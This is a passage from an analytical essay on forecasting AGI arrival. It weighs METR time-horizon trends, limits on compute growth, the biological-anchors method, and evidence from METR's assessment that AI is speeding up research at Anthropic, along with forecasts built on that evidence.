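The 19-month doubling time is very fragile. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled in about ten months, and at 36% it would have hardly grown at all. The mix of tasks also changed, since OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were handing over higher-level work than before. If a three-hour request in October was harder than one in March, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough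 to settle the question.

### How the date moves

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7,500 times as long as 16 minutes, so getting from one to the other takes about 13 doublings. At four months each, they take 51 months and end in spring 2031, about two years later than when starting from 16 hours. Naam himself accepts this point, noting that exponential growth closes even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. The table shows the year in which each starting horizon reaches 2,000 hours, counting from the end of 2026.

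| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 19 months | Doubling time that delays it to the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (benchmark, 50%) | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2038 | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours (benchmark, 80%) | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 | 18 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80%) | 2031 | 2034 | 2039 | 2047 | 13 months |
| 9 minutes (Google's tasks, 80%) | 2031 | 2034 | 2040 | 2048 | 12 months |

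If task length keeps growing at its 2019 to 2025 pace, every row in the table reaches a work-year by 2034. "No AGI by 2040" requires the doubling time to average at least a year, even from the lowest starting point, and only OpenAI's figures for 80% success suggest growth that slow. OpenAI's figures for 50% success start at 2.2 hours and double every five months, which would reach a work-year in early 2031.

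Much therefore depends on how reliable AI has to be. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and in most jobs it would be. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons because that would take many more very short tasks. On the curve METR uses, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of around five minutes. But people also fail, especially at long projects, and METR drops their failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures raises AI horizons by 28 to 47%. A fair comparison would hold AI to a skilled person's success rate on tasks of each length, which is close to 100% for a 16-minute errand and much lower for a year-long project. OpenAI's agents are furthest from that standard on the short tasks.

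### Whether a work-year horizon would be AGI

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and its reasons also apply to a 2,000-hour horizon. Its tasks come from a few technical fields. They suit someone new to a project, whereas most employees rely on years of context. They have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds from METR's own list of limitations that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others and rarely require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

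That goes too far, because the kind of work METR tests is also the kind that improves AI, and OpenAI's researchers do find agents useful. But length isn't the only thing that makes work hard. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Success rates vary more between these kinds of work than they drop from two-to-four-hour tasks to four-to-eight-hour ones.

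Checkable tasks could also be improving faster than other tasks because, like mathematical proofs, they give models a clear training signal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have done so for work that is harder to verify. METR reports exponential trends in several other domains, similar to the one for software but starting from different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

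METR and Naam therefore agree that horizons on real work are far below the benchmark figures. METR had said so before Naam wrote, and by his account the AI Futures Project had also warned that the gap could be large. These replies address the low starting point well, but not his evidence about speed. That evidence weakens the AI Futures Project's case most, because its forecasts are about AI research, which is also where OpenAI's figures come from. If other domains start a thousandfold lower but improve as fast as software, they lag by ten doublings, or a bit over three years. If they improve a quarter as fast, they take more than nine years to reach a horizon of one work-year even if they start level with software at 16 hours, and about seventeen years if they start at 16 minutes.

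The 2,000-hour target is a guess. Some year-long projects split into pieces that different workers can do in parallel, and METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. AI with a one-month horizon might manage many such projects, and one work-month (167 hours) is only 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Other jobs depend on what a person learns over years, which no task in METR's suite tests.

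### Whether the trend stays exponential

METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. It also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. The fit is therefore weak evidence about 2035.

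AI's time horizon could, in theory, be expected to grow faster than exponentially. People can work on projects of any length, so AI that matched them at everything would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. In a discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of its authors said the team had left out a faster-than-exponential forecast as too speculative, since nobody could say whether doublings speed up by 10% or 20% each time. The team's exponential forecasts had AI reaching a one-month horizon in 2027 or in 2029–2030, depending on the trend. A 40-hour horizon in late 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach one month around the middle of 2027.

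Small changes in the doubling time can greatly change the forecast if they repeat with every doubling. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in spring 2030. With a 16-minute horizon and an initial doubling time of 19 months, the same 10% speedup means that the horizon reaches a work-year in 2038 instead of 2047. But if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, a 16-minute horizon that now doubles every four months doesn't reach a work-year until 2042. Someone who accepts Naam's 16-minute starting point but expects today's benchmark pace can therefore still defend "no AGI by 2040", provided there is good reason to think that growth will slow steadily. One such reason is that much of the recent growth came from developers spending more on computing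 power, and they can't multiply that spending indefinitely.

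## Estimating when growth in computing power slows

Much of AI developers' progress has come from using more compute (computing power), and each year they have spent several times as much on it as the year before. This growth can't continue until 2040. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute. If its compute kept quadrupling every year, while each dollar bought 1.4 times as much as the year before, it would spend several hundred times the world's present yearly economic output in 2040 alone. Staff numbers can't keep growing at their current rate indefinitely either. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates that on current trends OpenAI would employ 32 billion people by July 2047.

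Many people who expect AGI to arrive late rely on the argument that AI progress will slow when compute stops growing fast. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, each later year brings less progress and so a smaller chance of AGI, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. How much this supports "no AGI by 2040" depends mostly on when compute growth slows and how much AI progress slows with it.

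### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | About 5x since 2020 |
| Compute available to OpenAI | About 4x in 2024 and 2025 |
| Spending on compute | 4x at Anthropic, 3x at OpenAI |
| New AI chips sold worldwide, by computing power | 2.5x since 2024, after 6x in 2023 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3x since mid-2024 |
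| Capital spending by the biggest cloud companies | 1.7x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, 8x annualised in part of 2026 |

The revenue figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and the others from Epoch AI, which gives a range of 4x to 6x for training runs. Its *AI scaling* covers chips and company spending, and its *AI data centers* covers power.

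Leading AI companies have been adding compute faster than the chip industry as a whole, which requires a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five, around 2031. After that, their compute can grow no faster than chip production.

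### Which limit comes first

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays when many chips work on one computation. It found that training compute could probably keep growing 4x a year to 2030, allowing a run of 2 × 10^29 operations. The Decoder reports that power and chip production were the tightest limits. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so reaching 2 × 10^29 would take about four more years of growth at the recent rate.

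Power supply has not yet slowed growth in computing power. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The largest sites now have about 1 gigawatt, and if the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 9 gigawatts in 2029. Cost may be the greater constraint. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so nine would cost about $340 billion, well above the $200 billion in the 2025 projection.

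Text may also run short. Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the largest model that companies could afford to train in 2028 would ideally learn from 1,400 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, most of low quality. Developers can reuse text about five times with little loss, and they can also train on video or on problems with checkable answers. A shortage of text would therefore make compute less useful but wouldn't stop its growth.

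Chip production and the money to expand it look likely to be the first limits on growth in computing power. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of chips, continued 4x growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8% of present world output. In June 2026, the biggest cloud companies were already on course to spend more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

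Construction time also limits growth in compute, because a new data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip plant takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2x a year, but Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for growth in OpenAI's compute spending is 3x a year.

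These estimates suggest that growth in the leading companies' compute will slow noticeably between about 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI adds that their compute would still keep growing, since constant spending adds new chips every year and the chips keep improving.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to forecast AGI's arrival from compute. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and then forecast when someone could afford that much. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, she described the date when training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the arrival date and said the real date might be earlier or later.

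Nobody knew how much compute was enough, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. A low anchor is the compute a brain uses in its first 30 years, about 10^24 operations if it performs about 10^15 a second. A very high anchor, which Davidson also used, is the total for all of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between these are estimates for training a neural network as large as a brain, which depend on whether it has to learn from tasks that last seconds or far longer. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution.

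She then projected how much companies would spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how much less compute the same result would need as algorithms improved. Multiplying the three gives "effective compute", and the forecast date is when this reaches the required amount.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI that can do most AI research, since that would soon lead to everything else. Her new figures imply an annual chance of about 4% in the early 2030s, 6% in the late 2030s and 2% in the 2040s. She said the chance drops because companies couldn't keep up the spending boom if it didn't produce transformative AI. Commenters thought the drop was too steep because nobody could know when spending would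 level off.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review, credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve steadily with compute and with getting spending and chip prices nearly right. Her worst error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they actually became about 3 times as efficient. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains, and had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x she expected.

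Over many orders of magnitude, that error can shift a forecast by a decade. Growing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3's level in 2020 takes about 22 years at 3.6x a year and 12 years at 10.7x a year, which moves the target date from 2042 to 2032. In a 2025 review, John Crox put updated growth rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, and the forecast moved to 2030.

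Critics have also attacked the anchors. David Roodman, in a review quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, objected that they come from frameworks that contradict one another. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022, which passed the low anchor without producing AGI. Because AGI hasn't arrived, nobody can say which of the higher anchors is right. If 2030 passes without AGI, the most likely explanation will be that it needs more compute than the corrected model assumes, and developers would then have to find the extra compute while growth in computing power was slowing.

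### Time horizons with less compute

The slowdown can also be applied to METR's time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, A. They also assume that researchers improve A by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

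Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Both sources of progress then depend on compute, which gives a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic. If the horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, c is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

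Whitfill and colleagues tested the fixed-power assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training data. The curves flattened a little at the largest sizes, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

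They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Tasks that take a person a month become feasible at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches them later, when compute is growing slowly. If the flattening at large sizes is real, one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

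The table applies their rule to the starting points from the previous section. It assumes that compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2028 and 1.4x a year after that, the growth better chips alone would provide if spending stopped rising. After 2028, each doubling of the horizon takes about four times as long.

| Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time before the slowdown | Work-year (2,000 hours) without a slowdown | Work-year with a slowdown |
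|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 2029 | 2030 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 2031 | 2037 |
| 16 minutes | 4 months | 2031 | 2038 |
| 16 minutes | 7 months | 2034 | 2051 |

Only the last row gives a date after 2040. It combines Naam's low starting point with the slower doubling rate from 2019 to 2025, the same period that Whitfill and colleagues used. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled roughly every four months, while OpenAI's compute has kept growing at about 4x a year. Growth in total compute therefore can't explain the faster doubling, and the last row is plausible only if whatever caused the speedup stops having that effect.

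### Reinforcement learning and the cost of thinking longer

The best candidate is reasoning training. From late 2024, companies trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let them use more compute to reason each time someone used them (inference). The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that both methods need large increases in compute to keep improving results. From charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model, he estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved results only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would then take a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

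Companies could afford the first large increases in reinforcement learning because it started as a small part of training costs. Once it makes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. More inference also raises the cost of every use, which the customer pays. If Ord is right, part of the speedup since 2024 was a one-time gain, and the doubling time should rise back towards seven months or longer.

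In 2025 Nesov raised a different doubt, that reinforcement learning may mostly make models more reliable at what they can already do. Researchers had compared models before and after this training, allowing each many attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original versions overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

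The evidence since then favours the optimists. METR's horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the drift back towards seven months had not begun. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. It also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6x. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10x a year and supply 3x to 4x, so serving customers may take chips away from research.

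### Whether better algorithms can fill the gap

Algorithmic progress matters most to this argument because it could continue after growth in compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has risen about 3.5x a year, close to the 3x that invalidated Cotra's forecast, though their confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

Their rule implies that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Erdil adds that many important improvements work only at large scale, so they may not appear until someone can afford a large run. Including human researchers in the model barely changes the result. Whitfill and colleagues roughly calculate that halving compute growth while hiring continued as before would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

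Others expect more from algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that limits on compute will somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and that extra investment in algorithms will partly make up for this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers could probably keep progress accelerating without more chips, a possibility the next section examines. A slowdown in compute would also probably take time to affect AI's abilities. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. On that estimate, a slowdown in compute in 2028 or 2029 would become obvious in AI's abilities only around 2031.

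### What a slowdown does to the chance of no AGI by 2040

A constant 15% annual chance of AGI from 2027 leaves a 10% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040. If the annual chance drops to 4% after 2031, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 rises to 31% (0.85^5 × 0.96^9). Both figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the annual chance.

The drop to 4% can be justified by assuming that the annual chance of AGI is proportional to the logarithmic growth of effective compute. If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year and algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, effective compute grows about a quarter as fast on a log scale, and the annual chance falls from 15% to 4%. If algorithms instead keep improving 3x a year, the chance falls only to about 9%. The last column below shows the extreme case in which AGI becomes impossible once the fast years end.

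| Last year with a 15% annual chance | Then 9% a year | Then 4% a year | Then 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 23% | 44% | 72% |
| 2031 | 19% | 31% | 44% |
| 2034 | 15% | 21% | 27% |

Each figure is the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040. Every case supports the weak version of the claim, which needs only 10 to 20%, though some only barely. None supports the strong version, even when AGI becomes impossible in 2029. Starting with a lower annual chance of AGI gives a higher figure. A constant 5% annual chance gives 49%, and cutting that chance to a quarter of its value after 2031 raises the figure to 69%. To reach 90% this way, a forecaster must already think AGI is unlikely in the next five years, when compute is growing fastest. The later slowdown is no reason to think so.

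Growth might also continue for longer than these cases assume. In 2025 Nesov thought a $140 billion training system was barely plausible for 2028, and a $770 billion one in 2030 was out of reach unless AI became far more capable first. Since then customers have begun to pay for much more of the expansion. Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, well above its compute bill, and Epoch AI concluded in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to its growth. However, revenue growth can stall. Erdil points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year during the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. Chip plants also take more than a year to build, however much money is available.

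Slower growth may also be enough to reach AGI by 2040. Nesov expects the slowdown but has still called 2040 without AGI unlikely, because ten more years of better chips and algorithms would probably be enough to produce it. His own figures make this less obvious. At 1.4x a year, compute grows only about 57-fold between the end of 2028 and the end of 2040. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows about 1,400-fold over that period, as much as it now grows in three years. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute grows as much as it would in about seven years at the present pace.

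Including the two fast years before the slowdown, the total progress by 2040 will equal between five and nine years at the 2026 rate. Someone who expects growth in compute to slow after 2028 and still claims "no AGI by 2040" is therefore in effect claiming that progress at its present speed would not produce AGI by the end of 2031, or by about the start of 2036 if algorithmic progress holds up as compute growth slows.

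## Judging whether AI research is speeding itself up

The slowdown estimates in the previous section assume that algorithms will keep improving at about today's pace, or more slowly once companies stop adding compute so fast. That assumption fails if AI takes over the research. Better AI would then find better algorithms, which would improve the AI further, and this cycle could keep speeding up even without new chips. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion, and it is the main reason some forecasters expect AGI within a few years. In November 2026, outside evaluators reported signs that an early stage of this may have begun at Anthropic.

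### When progress feeds on itself

The usual model is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues applied to time horizons, with total research effort, R, in place of experiment compute alone:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

As before, A is the efficiency of AI software, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The constant k sets the overall speed.

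As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy chips. If that growth is steady, software also improves at a steady rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. Forecasters usually quote the ratio r = λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

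Small differences in r matter a lot. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years |
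| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 10 months |

In 2025 Davidson, by then at Forethought, used 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 as his low, central and high estimates of r. A year earlier, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated r for several kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish (a little under 1) and programs that solve logic puzzles (about 3.5). The spread is wide partly because nobody has good records of how much effort went into past software, and partly because chess engines may be a poor guide to language models. Even a high r can't last forever, because software will eventually get close to its maximum efficiency.

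### Whether experiments would hold it back

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the calculation above leaves that out. A simple way to include it is to write research effort as a product of labour L and experiment compute K:

R = L^α × K^(1−α)

If the supply of chips is fixed, K stays constant and only L grows with A. Progress then accelerates only if r × α is above 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is one half and r has to exceed 2, so Davidson's central estimate of 1.2 would no longer be enough. The threshold is probably somewhat lower, because more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need.

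The formula still assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of compute without limit, which may be unrealistic. If testing takes half the time of every research project, and AI does everything else instantly, projects finish only twice as fast. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They found that it can do so easily in one version of their calculation, but hardly at all in a second version that allowed for the growing size of cutting-edge experiments.

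Forethought argues that automated researchers would get around the shortage by choosing better experiments and running smaller ones. Erdil thinks some improvements work only at large scale, and small experiments would miss those. Whitfill has since worked with Tom Cunningham of METR on a model of whether the feedback could sustain itself. Theory alone leaves r, α and the limits on substitution uncertain, so evidence from a company that already uses AI heavily in its research is especially valuable.

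### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and the use of AI agents. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

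METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company made roughly two years of progress in one. The result depends on which models and methods the analyst includes:

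| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

METR's AECI figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

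METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. To explain the change since then, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a big breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that none of them explains why it has lasted a year.

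People still run AI research, and AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR, however, that they saw early signs of such contributions. METR found no evidence that shortages of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

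The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. METR says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

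Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The finding is still more credible than a company's claim about itself. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to thezvi. Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. Its public report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated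 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

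Doubling the overall pace takes much more than making each researcher twice as productive, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Her estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

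Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months labour has to speed up even more to maintain the pace. Cotra guesses that the required speed-up is then about 10 times, which means each researcher thinking, typing and reading ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less, because people in large teams duplicate work and wait for one another.

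In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's newest model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra takes the match with her own estimate as some support, but her estimate is so rough that a poll result of 6 or 20 would have fit it almost as well.

If AI makes researchers ten times faster today and more than that next year, progress should keep accelerating, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also suggests caution, because the reported speed-up in labour doubled within months, while METR's main estimate fits a single, faster growth rate to the scores since October 2025. We would expect this pattern if returns were diminishing steeply and AI had to supply more and more labour just to keep progress at twice its earlier pace. The growth rate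 of the scores would have to keep rising in 2027 to show runaway acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Within a week, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated from METR's figures that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress. The new estimate is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in the group's earlier gradings AI had sped up research less than the scenario predicted.

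The group then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste (judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
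| Extend the growing amount that each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that a software-only explosion happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last date is later if the full model's runs must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

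The methods give similar dates, but most of them extrapolate from one company's data from the same year, and several also draw on the staff reports or METR's estimate. If the speed-up at Anthropic is smaller than METR estimates, or has other causes, nearly all the dates move later. The date from Davidson's model also applies only if a software-only explosion happens, which is the point in dispute.

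The February 2027 date is the weakest. The model gave METR's result a probability of under 4%, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then give the speed-up only a 20% chance of being real. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the chance is 56%. Lifland and colleagues accept the measurement and conclude that their model was wrong, which is reasonable because the model also rested on many guesses. But a model that failed this badly is a poor tool for dating what comes next, even after removing the runs that don't fit. The group looked for the cause of the failure and says it reached no strong conclusion.

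### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. A company that starts behind its rivals and then catches up will show an acceleration even if AI contributes nothing. METR lists a slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The speed-up of only 1.4 times across all developers fits this explanation, although METR says that Anthropic's models may instead be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

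The shift to reasoning models could also explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before that shift. But the timing fits badly, because companies started introducing reasoning training in late 2024 and Anthropic's scores began to rise faster only around October 2025.

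Mythos might also have been good because it was big. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic had used more compute than its trend implied, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. METR saw the company's compute figures and is confident that training compute did not accelerate, which mostly answers this concern. The same analysis also suggested that Anthropic may optimise its models for its own benchmarks. Outsiders can't test that until the company releases the newer models and Epoch AI scores them. Since AECI covers only checkable tasks, a real doubling on it could still mean slower gains on messy work, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks suggests.

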